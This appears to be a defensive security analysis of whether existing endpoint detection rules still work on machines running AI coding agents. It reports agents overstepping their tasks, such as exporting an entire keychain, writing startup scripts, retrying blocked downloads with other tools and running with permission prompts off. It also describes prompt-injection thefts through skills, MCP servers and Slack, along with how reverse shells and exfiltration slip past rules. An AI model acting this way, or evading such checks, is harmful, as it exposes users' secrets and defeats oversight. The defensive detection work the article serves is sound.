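The value of such a clue depends on how much more often intruders show it than harmless programs and users do. Suppose intruders cause 1 in 100 blocked downloads, and half of those intruders then try another tool. If 1% of harmless programs and users do the same, a switch raises the probability of an intruder from 1% to about 34%. If agents push the harmless figure to 20%, the same switch raises it to only about 2.5%. In this invented example, the clue loses most of its value even though attackers behave as before. The actual size of the loss is unknown. Sophos writes that harmless agents routinely switch methods, but its article gives one example and no count.

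Blocking can also increase the number of alerts. Codex's repeated attempts at one task produced more than four blocks under two different rules. A team that treats several different alerts from one machine as a sign of a serious attack would have escalated this case.

In the last example, Cursor used PowerShell to write a script called `Launch-EZConvert-ConsoleOnly.vbs` into the Windows startup folder, whose contents run whenever the user logs in. Malware often puts a file there to survive a restart, and Persist_2a blocks such writes unless they come from a trusted installer. Cursor may have been setting up a small conversion program for the developer, but Sophos did not have the script's contents and could not confirm this. Few coding tasks require a program that starts at every login, so the alert was reasonable whatever the script did.

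### How many of the alerts are noise?

*When the Whole Company Adopts AI* (Fishbein, 2026) gives figures on how often such alerts turn out to be harmless, which the Sophos examples do not show. The figures come from Intezer, a company that sells automated alert investigation. Of about 16.9 million alerts from many companies, roughly 73,000, or 0.43%, were related to AI. Fishbein classed 94.1% of these as noise, 5.8% as genuine risks and 0.02%, or about 15 alerts, as real attacks.

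Noise here means legitimate activity that set off a detection written before AI agents existed. Intezer investigated the alerts and sorted them by the underlying activity, but in its article it does not describe a second review of the labels or explain how it determined when each detection was written. The definition also combines two situations that Alahmadi and colleagues separate. Some examples are false alarms, such as the "Ransomware Operations detected" alert that the genuine, signed installer of the Claude desktop app set off at several customers. Others, such as agents running with their permission prompts switched off, involve behaviour that a security team might well want to know about.

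Fishbein names agents that run without permission prompts as the main genuine risk, but also as the largest single source of false positives. A detection for ClickFix, a scam that persuades people to paste a harmful command into their own computer, fires on agents in this mode. Only 37% of its alerts were benign, compared with 77% to 99% for the other noisy detections. Yet the article lists a ClickFix alert on Codex in this mode among its examples of noise. The split between 94.1% and 5.8% therefore depends partly on how Intezer chose to treat the command-line option that turns off permission prompts.

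The company's automated system rated the same alerts more severely than the final classification. It rated 79.8% of them benign, so at least 14.3% count as noise in the final classification although the system had rated them suspicious or malicious. It closed 81.7% of the alerts without showing them to an analyst, so it must have closed at least 1.9% of all alerts, or about 1,400, that it had not rated benign. It sent 5.4% to a human analyst.

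Some of the genuine risks came from agents that did what they were asked in a dangerous way. One agent that needed a single access token exported the entire macOS keychain, the system's store of passwords and keys, to a temporary file. There was no attacker, but every secret in the keychain was briefly exposed. In another case, Cursor used a known password-stealing technique to copy the memory of a running process, probably while debugging. Fishbein discusses this case under real attacks, but also writes that none of the confirmed attacks came from a company's own agent. The confirmed attacks were mainly phishing emails that used the names of AI companies as bait. The 73,000 AI-related alerts include alerts about such emails and about employees who connected ChatGPT to company accounts, so they do not all concern agents at work on a computer.

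Intezer reports that AI-related alerts increased by 685% between February and June 2026, to almost eight times the February figure. It applies this percentage to the share of these alerts in one place and to their number in another. It also mentions 18-fold growth in six months without reconciling the two figures. The direction is clear, since every full month was higher than the one before, but the rise may reflect more agents, more alerts per agent, or both.

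### Is a 94% noise share unusual?

Fishbein does not say what share of the other 16.8 million alerts was noise, so the article does not show that agents make alerts less reliable. Security teams saw high shares of harmless alerts long before coding agents existed. One analyst told Alahmadi and colleagues that 99% of his team's alarms were false positives, and the researchers concluded that most of these were benign triggers.

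In *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, Yang, Chen and colleagues analysed 115 million network alerts from 2018 to 2022 at a supercomputing centre in Illinois. They found that 49% were benign triggers, at least 27% were failed attack attempts, and 0.01% were connected to successful attacks. Intezer's 0.02% of real attacks is not unusually low by comparison. The difference is that more than a quarter of the Illinois alerts at least had an attacker behind them. But the researchers warn that their results may not apply to endpoint alerts, and their network was unusually open to outside users.

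An earlier Intezer publication, *Alert fatigue is costing you* (Schonberg, 2026), reports that more than half of endpoint alerts were not automatically mitigated, and that nearly 9% of those were confirmed malicious. That is hundreds of times the 0.02% for AI-related alerts, which suggests that agent alerts are less likely to point to an attack. The size of the gap means little, though, because the 9% figure excludes alerts that the endpoint software had already dealt with, and the AI-related alerts include emails and logins.

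According to the *2026 Threat Hunting Report* (2026) from CrowdStrike, another endpoint-security vendor, agent-triggered detection leads are "now tracking at 2.5x the rate of human-triggered leads". A lead is a signal that the company's threat hunters and automated systems assess, and very few become alerts: there are 14 million leads a day, but only about 36,000 customer notifications a year. CrowdStrike's press release (2026) instead says that agent-triggered leads grew at 2.5 times the rate, which could be true even if agents triggered far fewer leads than people. CyberScoop's article *CrowdStrike* supports the report's version, quoting senior vice president Adam Meyers as saying that agent-driven behaviour had surged past human triggers. Neither version shows how many of the leads were harmless.

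### What the shares leave out

A rule's false-positive rate can't be calculated from these shares, because neither Sophos nor Intezer publishes the total number of harmless sessions, including those without an alert. Credential rules that account for 56.2% of blocking hits could interrupt one agent session in ten or one in 100,000. The shares also don't show how many machines ran agents. Recall can't be calculated either, because neither company tested its rules against a known set of attacks and counted how many they caught.

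Sophos does not state how many machines had hits, but the percentages suggest a small number. The shares of the four credential rules are 42.6%, 36.2%, 12.8% and 8.5%, which match 20, 17, 6 and 4 out of 47 after rounding. The three published shares for blocking tactics match 41, 21 and 3 out of 73. Multiples of these totals would also fit, and a very large total could fit by coincidence, so this is only an inference. If it is right, the most detailed public account of agents and endpoint rules is based on a few dozen machines, and a single popular skill such as `/browse` could easily determine which rule ranks first.

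Intezer's alert counts have a different weakness, since one busy installation can dominate them. One detection at one customer produced 55% of all AI-related alerts with a "critical" verdict. It fired because an agent was using the Windows program `Expand.exe` to set up a shell environment, which the detection misclassified as an intruder moving tools between machines.

Sophos and Intezer both sell detection products, but Sophos benefits if customers believe its existing rules work as designed, while Intezer benefits if they believe nobody can handle the alerts by hand. Both found that most of the agent activity they examined was harmless, so that finding is more credible than it would be from either company alone. The published command lines are stronger evidence than the percentages because other researchers can run them and see which rules fire.

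### Which rules to tune and which to keep

Sophos proposes tuning some rules to account for known, harmless agent behaviour and letting others continue to fire because the activity is risky whoever starts it. The company does not assign each example to a group, but it says defenders have good reason to flag decrypting browser credentials, reading out Credential Manager, writing to startup folders and trying one built-in download tool after another. Of its main examples, this leaves the PowerShell formatting rule as the obvious one to tune. Sophos calls its analysis a first pass and describes the shift as still small with a clear trend, although one week of data cannot show a trend.

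Fishbein recommends that teams start with the noisiest old detections that fire at high severity on routine agent work. If teams leave these detections alone, analysts may stop reading the alerts. On one developer's Mac, Elastic found that noisy agent-related alerts came before the activity that mattered.

The Hacker News, reporting on the Sophos analysis, suggests adding exceptions to execution rules based on the agent's parent process, its working directory or the reputation of the download source, but advises against such exceptions for credential access. An exception for everything that `claude.exe` starts would remove most false alarms, but the rule would also miss commands that a hijacked agent starts from `claude.exe`. A narrower exception for downloads from python.org would have let Codex fetch its installer, and the rule would still fire if Codex used `certutil` to download a program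 from an unknown server.

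## Do reverse-shell rules still work?

A reverse-shell rule is most likely to work unchanged if it fires only when a shell's input and output lead to a network connection. Attackers often connect a shell this way, and agents normally don't. This is an inference from how the two kinds of shell work. Nobody has published a test of such a rule on agent sessions, and the ACE corpus contains no reverse shells. A rule that instead requires an interactive terminal misses an agent's shells, and one that looks for programs that connect out and start shells matches nearly every coding agent.

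### How a rule recognises a reverse shell

Firewalls usually block connections from outside to an internal machine but let the machine connect out, for example to download updates. A reverse shell exploits this by connecting from the inside. In *Hunting reverse shells*, Pellitteri and Susini (2025) describe how such shells work on Linux and how their employer, Sysdig, detects them.

Every Linux program has three standard channels, numbered 0 for input, 1 for output and 2 for error messages. When a person types in a terminal window, all three lead to the terminal. In the simplest reverse shell, a program opens a connection to the attacker, uses the system call `dup2` to point the three channels at that connection, and then replaces itself with a shell through `execve`. The channels stay open during the replacement, so the shell reads its commands from the attacker and sends its results back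 to them.

A rule can catch this at two moments. Falco's stable `dup` rule fires at the redirection, as soon as one of the three channels leads to an IPv4 or IPv6 connection. Pellitteri and Susini criticise this condition because it can fire several times for one reverse shell, once for each redirected channel. It also doesn't require a shell, so harmless programs that send their output over the network trigger it too. Falco also warns that the rule may be noisy.

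Sysdig's newer rule, *Reverse Shell Detected*, fires when a shell starts with a network connection as its input and the same connection as its output or error channel. It has CRITICAL priority, whereas Falco's rule has only NOTICE. Falco's open-source engine now supports the fields that the newer rule uses, so a team could write the same rule for it. Tracee, another open-source sensor, takes an approach closer to that of Falco's existing rule. According to Aqua Security's *Process standard input/output over socket detected*, Tracee's rule combines the opening of a connection with the duplication of its socket, the program's end of the connection.

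### Why an agent's shell looks different

The agent runtime holds the network connection. It normally sends commands to the shell through a pipe, which connects two programs on the same machine, and reads the results from another pipe. Anthropic's *bash tool*, a guide for developers who build their own agents, includes sample code that starts bash with pipes on its input, output and error channels. The sample keeps one shell open for many commands, while the agents the Sysdig researchers recorded start a new shell for each. This difference doesn't affect the rule, which only checks where the channels lead.

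| Situation | Program that holds the network connection | Where the shell's input and output lead |
|---|---|---|
| A developer types commands | none needed | a terminal |
| An agent runs a command | the agent runtime | usually local pipes |
| Direct reverse shell | the shell itself | the connection to the attacker |
| Relayed reverse shell | a separate relay program | local pipes |

When a hijacked agent runs a command that opens a direct reverse shell, the agent's own shell still uses pipes, but the new shell's channels lead to the attacker's machine. The rule checks only the new shell's channels, so it doesn't matter whether a web server, a person or an agent started that shell. The rule should therefore catch direct reverse shells as reliably under an agent as it does elsewhere.

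The rule should also fire rarely on legitimate work, because coding, building and testing hardly ever require a shell attached to a network connection. It accepts only IPv4 and IPv6 connections, so it ignores the pairs of connected local sockets that some runtimes use instead of pipes. Pellitteri and Susini describe these pairs as common in Node.js programs, and Gemini CLI runs under Node.js, so its shells may have them as input and output. The rule could still fire on harmless work if a developer asked an agent to test a remote-administration tool or solve a security exercise. That would be a benign trigger, since the agent really would have opened a reverse shell.

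The `dup` rule can misfire in more ways. If an agent writes a small network server that sends its output straight to a connection, testing the server in a container could trigger the rule even though no shell is involved.

The nearest thing to a measurement is Pellitteri and Susini's remark that Sysdig's reverse-shell rules have "pretty low" false-positive rates. They give no figures and don't separate the narrow rule from the company's other reverse-shell rules. They attribute some false positives to remote terminals in the editor VS Code and to the servers of Windsurf and Cursor, two editors with built-in agents. So the rules' maintainers have already seen false alarms from agent software.

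Because the rules' recall is unchanged, their gaps remain too. Falco's stable `dup` and netcat rules apply only in containers, and its netcat rule for programs outside containers is in the optional sandbox group. By default, none of them covers an agent that runs directly on a Linux laptop. A third stable rule does cover such a laptop, and it fires on outgoing SSH connections to certain unusual ports. According to Falco, it can detect reverse shells over SSH, but it misses those that use the standard port.

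### When another program holds the connection

In a relayed reverse shell, one program connects to the attacker and passes commands to a shell through local pipes. Meterpreter, a widely used attack tool, works this way, as do many reverse shells written in Go or Java. The shell's input and output aren't connected directly to the network, so the narrow rule doesn't trigger. The attacker can also avoid using a shell by having the relay program run each command directly.

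For relayed shells, Sysdig has rules that track several steps. In Pellitteri and Susini's example, a program starts, connects out, opens pipes, copies itself and rearranges the copy's channels. A shell then starts with pipes as its input and output. An agent runtime can go through the same steps on every task. The main difference is that the connection leads to the model provider instead of an attacker.

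Sysdig deals with the resulting false alarms by adding exceptions for known harmless programs. A rule that needs a new exception for each agent runtime does not strictly work unchanged, although customers may feel that it does because Sysdig updates the rules centrally.

In *Detecting Shadow AI*, Canale and Soulis (2026) explain why knowing more about processes and connections doesn't necessarily solve this problem. Their rules were meant to find agents that employees run without their company's approval, not to detect reverse shells. They describe what they call behavioural twins, two programs that behave identically but contact different services. One might send requests to a language model and run commands between the replies, while the other does the same with a software registry.

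The researchers state the argument formally. Let β(p) be the behaviour of a program p, meaning its process tree, the kinds of programs in it, and the number and timing of its connections. Programs a and b are twins if β(a) = β(b), even if the names of the software or remote services differ. A detector f that uses only β must give both the same result, so f(a) = f(b). If a is an agent and b is not, the detector either misses the agent or wrongly flags its twin. The researchers call this argument trivial, and it does not rule out detectors that use richer behaviour, such as the timing with which a model's reply arrives.

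To see how much the problem matters in practice, they tested two simple rules on a Windows laptop. The first fires when an interpreter or similar host program, such as Python or Node.js, has both a connection to port 443, the usual port for encrypted web traffic, and a shell as a child or grandchild process. The second applies the same test to any program. They ran 12 synthetic agents, 3 AI components that are not agents by themselves, and 9 benign workloads, five times each. Most of the agents were small scripts that contacted a real model service every few seconds with an invalid key and sent harmless commands to a shell. Three of the benign workloads were twins of the agents, which ran the same scripts but contacted the Python and npm package registries and Microsoft Graph, a business data service, instead of a model service.

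The results look different if one treats the rules as reverse-shell detectors. None of the 24 programs was an attack, so every match would then be a false alarm:

| Harmless programs | Number | Interpreter rule fired | Any-program rule fired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic agents | 12 | 9 | 10 |
| AI components | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Behavioural twins | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Other developer workloads | 6 | 1 | 1 |

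The any-program rule fired on 15 of the 24. It flagged 10 of 12 agents, which Canale and Soulis count as good recall. When the target is a reverse shell, those 10 are false positives, a rate of 83% on agents. The rule missed one agent that used a model on the same machine and another that controlled a browser without starting a shell. Both rules flagged one developer workload, `npm install`, which downloads packages and runs their installation scripts. On the rest of the laptop, the any-program rule also flagged VS Code and `explorer.exe`, the program behind the Windows desktop.

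These percentages depend on which programs the researchers chose, and the researchers built their synthetic agents to be easy to detect. Even so, the twins show that on a developer's machine, connecting out and starting a shell is too common a combination to indicate an attack.

The researchers' own program, Agent Detector, also checks which service a program contacts. It flagged none of the nine benign workloads and found all 12 agents in at least three of five runs, although the researchers had corrected some of its rules after seeing earlier results on the same bench. A rule for relayed shells could use the same information to exempt an agent runtime only while the runtime's connections go to its model provider. If a hijacked agent started a separate relay program, the relay would have its own connection to a different address, and the rule would still fire.

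Destination checks have limits too. Several model providers share a content delivery network, a set of servers that also handles traffic for unrelated sites, so a network address alone doesn't identify the provider. In a test of long-lived connections to four such providers, Agent Detector relied on recent name lookups stored by Windows, and after 295 seconds it could attribute none of the connections. Attackers can also use a familiar destination. Hernández and Lo Prete cite SesameOp, malware that received its commands through OpenAI's Assistants API, as Microsoft documented in July 2025. A rule that exempted that service without also checking which program made the connection could have missed this kind of relay.

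### Does a terminal separate intruders from agents?

Falco's *Terminal shell in container* rule matches only shells that have a terminal, and agents differ in whether they provide one. The documentation page *Bash tool* (2026) for OpenClaw, an open-source agent, lists pipes as the default and a real terminal as an option. According to OpenOxide's *Command Execution*, a set of notes on the source code of the coding agent Aider, Aider runs commands in an interactive shell with a terminal on Unix systems if the user started Aider from a terminal.

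A shell whose input and output are pipes can still belong to a terminal session, which is what the clause `proc.tty != 0` tests. On Linux, a program passes this membership on to the programs it starts unless it deliberately detaches them. If a developer starts an agent from a terminal window, the agent's shells may therefore satisfy the clause. An automated build often has no terminal, in which case the shells don't satisfy it.

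Falco's published rule should not fire in any of these cases, because an agent's shell starts under a runtime already running in the container and so doesn't meet the rule's `container_entrypoint` clause. The rule may fire once when the developer opens a terminal in the container to launch the agent, but not on the agent's commands.

This silence avoids false alarms, but the rule also misses a reverse shell opened by a hijacked agent, because that shell too starts under a program already running in the container. It would usually miss a reverse shell under a compromised web server for the same reason. The rule was designed to record when someone enters a container from outside, and it still does that when the container holds an agent.

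Locally written versions of the rule may behave differently. iximiuz Labs publishes a shorter version for teaching, without the entrypoint requirement. A team that copied it would get an alert whenever an agent opened a shell with a terminal, whatever command the shell ran. If the team also removed the terminal clause, every other shell that an agent opened in a container would trigger an alert too. That would have produced at least five alerts in 10 seconds in the session that the Sysdig researchers recorded.

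### The tunnels on a developer's Mac

Outsiders can also reach a machine through a reverse tunnel, without a reverse shell. A program on the machine connects out to a relay service, which assigns a public web address and passes visitors' requests back through the connection. Visitors can then reach a local service, such as a web page for managing an application, even if the firewall blocks incoming connections. Developers use these tunnels to show colleagues unfinished work, but attackers also use them to keep access to a machine.

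On July 23, 2026, two separate searches led Elastic to the same developer's Mac. One began with a domain's poor reputation and the other with alerts about program behaviour. Claude Code was running with an option that reduces permission prompts. Its shells had carried out a sequence of actions that set off several rules:

| Activity under Claude Code | Alert |
|---|---|
| `curl` waited for a login page at a tunnel address, sent a user name and password, and fetched a summary of spending | *Unusual Network Connection to Suspicious Top Level Domain* |
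| `cloudflared`, Cloudflare's tunnel program, contacted the service that publishes local applications | *Unusual Network Connection to Suspicious Web Service* |
| commands created and loaded LaunchAgents, entries that macOS can run at each login, to keep the application and its tunnels available | *Persistence via GenAI Tool* |
| `pgrep` and similar commands checked for related processes | *Process Discovery via Built-In Applications* |

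Elastic's endpoint software also classified a copy of ngrok, another tunnel program, as a malicious file. No reverse-shell rule appears among the alerts. This is expected because a tunnel program forwards traffic to a local service and needs no shell attached to the connection.

The alerts correctly reported that a program contacted tunnel services that attackers often abuse, and that the connection was set up to survive a logout. Elastic's sensor had not captured the arguments to `cloudflared`, so Elastic had to reconstruct the exact command, but the contact with Cloudflare's tunnel service was recorded.

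The purpose remained unclear because the evidence fits either an attack or a developer asking Claude Code to publish a private dashboard and make sure the link worked. The password was visible in the command line, and the command tried the login page repeatedly until it got an answer, much as malware checks in with its operator. The status messages included a Russian word for "check", which could suggest an attacker's origin. If a developer did make the request, the agent would have logged in to test the page, fetched the spending figures to confirm that it was showing data, and added LaunchAgents to keep the dashboard available after a restart.

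Reputation data couldn't show whether the agent was following the developer's request or had been hijacked by outside text. Security products flag the addresses of free tunnel services because criminals use them, but a flag is weak evidence about any particular customer. The agent's signed program file didn't help either, since a hijacked agent runs from the same file. Elastic didn't have the developer's request or any outside text that had influenced the agent, so it left both explanations open. It advised teams to keep such alerts at high severity, even when a trusted agent is the parent process.

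That advice makes sense because, if the dashboard has a weak password, a stranger can misuse it whether an attacker or a well-meaning developer published it. The alert is therefore still enough reason for an analyst to close the tunnel quickly and ask about its purpose afterwards. Declaring an intrusion and replacing every password on the machine would require more evidence, because the alert is now only weak evidence that an attacker is present.

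The case only partly supports the claim that old rules transfer. *Persistence via GenAI Tool* is specific to AI tools, so its alert isn't evidence about older rules. The two network rules are general, judging by their names, and they fired without any reference to the agent, but they depend on the destination. Agents can open tunnels without being asked, as one reportedly did during a training run at Alibaba, and a tunnel to a private server with an ordinary domain name might not match either rule.

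## Do exfiltration rules still work?

Stealing data looks less unusual than opening a reverse shell. It involves reading a file and sending its contents over the network, which a coding agent also does whenever its model runs on a provider's servers. Rules about upload tools and suspicious destinations still match the same events when an agent causes them. A rule that matches a sensitive read followed by a send also matches normal agent work, unless it ignores the connection to the model provider. Most exfiltration rules miss a stolen key sent through a service the company allows. These conclusions rest mainly on the rules' published conditions, because the one test on agent sessions, the port of Falco's rules to the ACE corpus, gives separate figures for only two network rules.

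### Four kinds of rule

The most direct way to detect exfiltration is to look for a sensitive file read followed by a network send. A close published example is Elastic's *GenAI Process Performing Encoding/Chunking Prior to Network Activity*, which matches when an AI tool encodes or compresses data and then makes a network connection. Elastic wrote this rule for agents, so it doesn't show whether older rules work on them. Elastic says legitimate AI tools rarely encode data before connecting, but gives no figures.

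Falco evaluates one event at a time, so its published rules cover only the first half of the sequence, the file read, and not the connection that follows. One of its incubating rules fires at priority ERROR when a program unrelated to SSH reads a file in an SSH directory. The rule has to exempt SSH programs because `ssh` normally follows the same sequence, reading a private key and then logging in to another machine.

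Some sensors don't record when a file is opened. Elastic's *GenAI Process Accessing Sensitive Files* is meant to detect AI tools opening credential files, SSH keys or browser data. But according to a note from the rule's source, reproduced on detection.fyi, only file-creation events are available on Linux. The rule therefore can't fire there when an agent opens an existing key, and a team that receives no alerts might wrongly conclude that its agents never open one.

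Other rules look for an upload tool run with arguments that suggest exfiltration. Elastic's *Potential Data Exfiltration via Rclone* concerns `rclone`, a legitimate program for synchronising files. Attackers use it to copy files to cloud storage, with filters that select the file types they want, and often rename the program to look like a backup or security utility. Falco's closest rule fires when a tool such as `rsync`, `scp` or `sftp` starts in a container, whatever its arguments. Google Cloud's *Exfiltration* describes a similar detector and says that the tool may be moving files in either direction. Falco covers `curl` and `wget` in a separate rule about downloads, so a `curl` upload may match neither rule.

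A third group of rules checks the destination. Falco has a rule for connections to attackers' known servers, but it never fires until a team fills in the list of addresses. Falco has deprecated and disabled both this rule and one that alerts on every destination outside an approved list. It still offers an incubating rule for UDP network traffic on unusual ports, but warns that the rule is noisy. Elastic's *Update v8.19.12* lists a rule for AI tools that connect to domains with endings criminals often use, such as `.top` and `.xyz`. Elastic reasons that legitimate AI services use well-established endings. That is a reasonable description of the services, but an agent may also need to visit other sites for its task.

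Finally, a rule can look for an unusual volume of outgoing data, though a single Falco condition cannot add up a session's traffic. Such a rule is also hard to publish for general use because no single limit suits every machine. A team would have to set its own limit using traffic that includes its agents' activity.

### The model connection as a permanent way out

Suppose a developer asks an agent why an application can't reach its database. The agent opens the configuration file, which contains the database's address and password. The model runs remotely, so the agent runtime sends the file's text to the model provider in its next request. The password has now left the machine as part of the assigned task. The company can't block connections to the provider without disabling the agent.

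The sensor records a file being opened and then data leaving over an encrypted connection. The system calls don't show which of the encrypted bytes came from the file. The connection also carries prompts, source code and command output. In the session that Hernández and Lo Prete recorded, the runtime contacted the provider between every two commands, so a send would have soon followed any file read.

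This makes the send condition in a read-then-send rule much less useful. If nearly every agent session sends data after a read, the rule produces about as many alerts as one that checks only for the read.

Whether a rule matches can also depend on how the agent reads the file. If the runtime reads the file with its built-in reader, one process both reads the password and sends it. If the agent runs `cat` instead, `cat` reads the file and passes the text to the runtime, which sends it. A rule that requires both events in one process can match the first case but not the second, although the same password goes to the same provider. A rule that requires a new connection after the read may match neither, since the runtime keeps its connection open.

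A team can repair the rule by ignoring data that the runtime sends to its model provider. The rule would still cover other programs that read a secret and then connect somewhere themselves, as `curl` did when an altered skill made an agent upload the user's SSH keys. As with relayed reverse shells, the exception must name both the runtime and the provider, and a rule that needs this exception does not work unchanged.

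An alert on the debugging session may be correct. A company may have approved a provider for source code but not for production passwords, and a network rule that allows the provider's address does not specify which data may be sent there. If the company's policy forbids sending the password, the right response is to replace it and move it out of the file. Isolating the developer's machine would not help, because no attacker is on it.

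### Three sessions

The differences between the rules are easier to see on specific sessions. In the first, an agent debugs a configuration file that holds a key and sends its contents only to the model provider. In the second, a developer asks an agent to upload a harmless test file to the company's test server, and the agent uses `curl`. In the third, hidden instructions make an agent send a private SSH key to an unknown server, also with `curl`. The results below follow from the rules' logic and are not measurements:

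| Kind of rule | Debugging the configuration file | Uploading the test file | Sending the SSH key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive read, then send | fires if the file is on the sensitive list and the provider's connection counts | silent | fires |
| Upload tool with telling arguments | silent | fires if the rule covers `curl` uploads | fires if the rule covers `curl` uploads |
| Destination or port | silent | silent if the team has approved the test server | fires if the server is on a block list, uses an unusual port or counts as unfamiliar |
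| Volume | usually silent | fires if the file is large enough | silent, because a key is only a few kilobytes at most |

The upload-tool rule can't distinguish the requested upload from the theft, because the two commands differ only in the file and the address. Before agents, a team could partly rely on knowing which machines had a reason to upload files from the command line. Now any machine with an agent may upload files this way when a developer asks for an upload, without the developer knowing which tool the agent chose.

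A rule based on data volume can wrongly flag a large test file and miss a leaked key. It is better suited to detecting the theft of a whole database or source-code archive, but an agent's ordinary traffic might hide some of that too, because the runtime sends the provider a growing conversation.

A read-then-send rule classifies all three sessions correctly if it ignores the runtime's connection to the provider. The rule still depends on which files it lists as sensitive. Elastic distinguishes project files, which AI tools legitimately read, from credential stores, but a configuration file that contains a key is both. If the list includes such files, the rule will fire whenever an agent's shell command reads one and then connects out for a legitimate reason, such as running the application. If the list omits them, a hijacked agent can steal the key without an alert.

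Hernández and Lo Prete cite a real theft that raises the same problem. A malicious MCP server made the code editor Cursor run a shell command that used `curl` to send out credentials from `~/.cursor/mcp.json`, the file in which Cursor stores its MCP settings. Cursor has to read this file to work, while `curl` normally has no reason to. A useful rule therefore has to specify which program normally reads which secret, and someone has to add that information for each new agent.

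### What if the key leaves through an allowed service?

Suppose the hijacked agent in the third session commits the key to a public code repository, on a hosting service the developer uses every day, instead of sending it to an unknown server. The destination and volume rules do not fire, and `git push` is not on the usual list of upload tools. A read-then-send rule fires only if it also covers sends to approved services, but then it fires on much legitimate work too.

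Elastic's *GenAI Process Connection to Unusual Domain* rule shows how wide the approved range has to be. It is meant to detect attackers' control channels and data theft, and it fires when an AI tool on macOS contacts a domain for the first time within a set period. To avoid alerts during normal work, the published rule exempts a long list of domains, including those of GitHub, Google's APIs, the model-sharing site Hugging Face, OpenAI, and Cloudflare's R2 storage.

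Many of these services let anyone open an account, so an entry for all of R2's storage addresses, for example, covers an attacker's storage as well as the company's own. The domain shows who runs the service, but not which customer receives the data. The account name may appear in a command line, where a sensor can record it. Otherwise it is usually inside the encrypted request, where a rule on system calls can't use it.

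Microsoft's *SesameOp novel backdoor uses OpenAI Assistants API for command and control* (2025) describes attackers who relied on this. Microsoft's incident responders found the malware in July 2025 while investigating a months-long intrusion, apparently for espionage. SesameOp used OpenAI's Assistants API, a service for building custom AI assistants, to exchange messages with the attackers. It is not an AI agent and ran no language model.

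The malware contained a key to an OpenAI account. It fetched the account's list of assistants and read their description fields, which held one of three words. It waited when the description was `SLEEP`. `Payload` meant that a command was ready, so the malware fetched an encrypted message, deleted the message and the assistant, and ran the command on the victim's machine. It then compressed and encrypted the output, posted it as a new message, and created another assistant with the description `Result` so that the attackers could find the output.

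A destination rule that trusted OpenAI would have allowed all of these connections. The malware needed no separate upload tool, and compression kept the messages small. A read-then-send rule could have fired only if a command read a file on the rule's list of sensitive files.

The attackers had made Microsoft's Visual Studio development utilities load malicious libraries, and the investigators found the SesameOp malware by searching for other utilities that loaded unusual libraries. The endpoint alert that Microsoft lists for the attack covers this method of loading code, not the network traffic. OpenAI, which had evidence that the victim lacked, identified the key and the account and found that the account had made only limited API calls.

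Microsoft published a search query that lists each program that contacted `api.openai.com`, with the number of connections, devices and days. Any result would deserve attention on a network where nobody uses OpenAI's services, but the list will contain many legitimate entries where developers run Codex CLI. A Visual Studio utility contacting that address would probably still stand out there, but malware running under Python or Node.js could share a program name with legitimate AI tools.

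Elastic's *Connection to Common Large Language Model Endpoints* also checks both the program and the destination. It exempts browsers, as well as programs with a trusted signature from companies such as Anthropic and Google. This works better against malware like SesameOp than checking the address alone. It does nothing against a hijacked agent, because the agent's program file still has its valid signature. Such an agent could even upload a stolen file to its own model provider using the attacker's API key. The program and the address would both be as expected, and only the account inside the encrypted request would be wrong.

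Data has also left through ordinary services without an attacker. OpenAI, for example, disclosed unauthorised uploads to a paste site and a file-hosting service. A list of criminals' addresses would not have caught these uploads, but a rule that allowed only approved destinations could have, if neither service was on the approved list.

Hernández and Lo Prete mention another route, in which hidden instructions in Slack messages caused Slack's AI assistant to expose credentials through a deceptive link. If a user clicks such a link, their browser makes the connection and sends the secret in the web address. A rule that monitors only the agent's processes would not detect that connection.

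### How well can system calls reveal theft?

Existing rules may miss thefts that a better detector could find in the same events. King and colleagues measured this for three ways of stealing credentials in the ACE corpus. They averaged the AUROC of ten detectors, none of which is an existing detection rule: the seven trained ones and three general-purpose language models that received labelled examples. The training data or examples included the same kinds of attack as the test:

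| How the secret was taken | Malicious sessions | AUROC from system calls | AUROC from transcript and tool list | AUROC from both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copied through logging | 244 | 0.976 | 0.586 | 0.970 |
| Credential file read directly | 227 | 0.882 | 0.876 | 0.978 |
| Network traffic redirected | 37 | 0.794 | 0.791 | 0.871 |

The logging attacks show why system calls are worth recording. In these attacks, tampered MCP servers copied secrets while doing the job the agent had requested. Neither the read nor the copy appeared in the transcript, so a detector limited to the transcript did little better than guessing. But the server still had to use system calls to open and write files, and these left a record.

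The same gap affects rules that check an agent's tool calls instead of system calls. Grasso's *Introducing Prempti* describes an experimental Falco project whose default rules check tool calls for exfiltration and other threats. Prempti checks each call as the agent declares it, so it can block a request to read `~/.ssh/`, but it does not record the system calls that follow. If the agent asks a tampered server for a repository's status and the server also copies a password, the declared call looks harmless.

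For direct reads, where the agent opens the credential file itself, the transcript and the kernel's record were about equally useful on their own, and combining them worked better than either. That makes sense, because the transcript contains the tool call and the kernel's record contains the matching file access. The transcript may also show why the agent opened the file, which an analyst needs to know to tell debugging from theft.

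Redirected traffic was the hardest to detect, but the figures for it are the least certain because they come from only 37 malicious sessions. King and colleagues had prepared a version in which a web page contained instructions for the agent to send data to an attacker's address, but the model refused every time. The successful redirections therefore came from tampered servers, which can redirect data without the model's compliance. An agent whose model is more likely to follow such instructions might leave different traces.

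The detectors that work on numbers use counts and ratios, such as the number of writes relative to reads. These inputs contain neither file names nor the order of events, so the detectors did not rely on a read-then-send sequence. This suggests that system calls contain signs of theft that the usual rules don't look for. But a team may not be able to match the detectors' accuracy with one simple threshold, because each detector learned from labelled attacks how to combine its inputs.

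The researchers labelled some of the thefts using a test that was close to a read-then-send rule. The test works well in a laboratory because they chose the address that collected the stolen data. A security team knows the credential file's name but usually has to guess which destination belongs to an attacker.

In ACE, the median benign session made 24 calls to `sendto`, a system call for sending data, and the median malicious session made 28. At the 99th percentile, the counts were 241 and 251. These figures give no reason to expect a simple limit on sends to separate the two groups. They are only indirect evidence about the volume of data sent during theft, because they count calls rather than bytes and include malicious sessions without theft.

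In one illustrative trace from the study, a process opens a file of cloud credentials, reads 412 bytes, connects to the collection server and sends 512 bytes, all within about five milliseconds. A volume rule would not fire because the transfer is so small, and an unusual-port rule would not fire because the connection uses port 443, as ordinary encrypted web traffic does.

The collection server in the laboratory accepted every connection, whereas a firewall on a real network might refuse some, so the network events of a real theft may differ. None of the attacks sent data to a code host or storage service that developers rely on. The AUROC of 0.976 is therefore weak evidence of how well a detector would catch a secret leaving through an approved service, where it could not use the destination to recognize the theft.

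## Do privilege-escalation rules still work?

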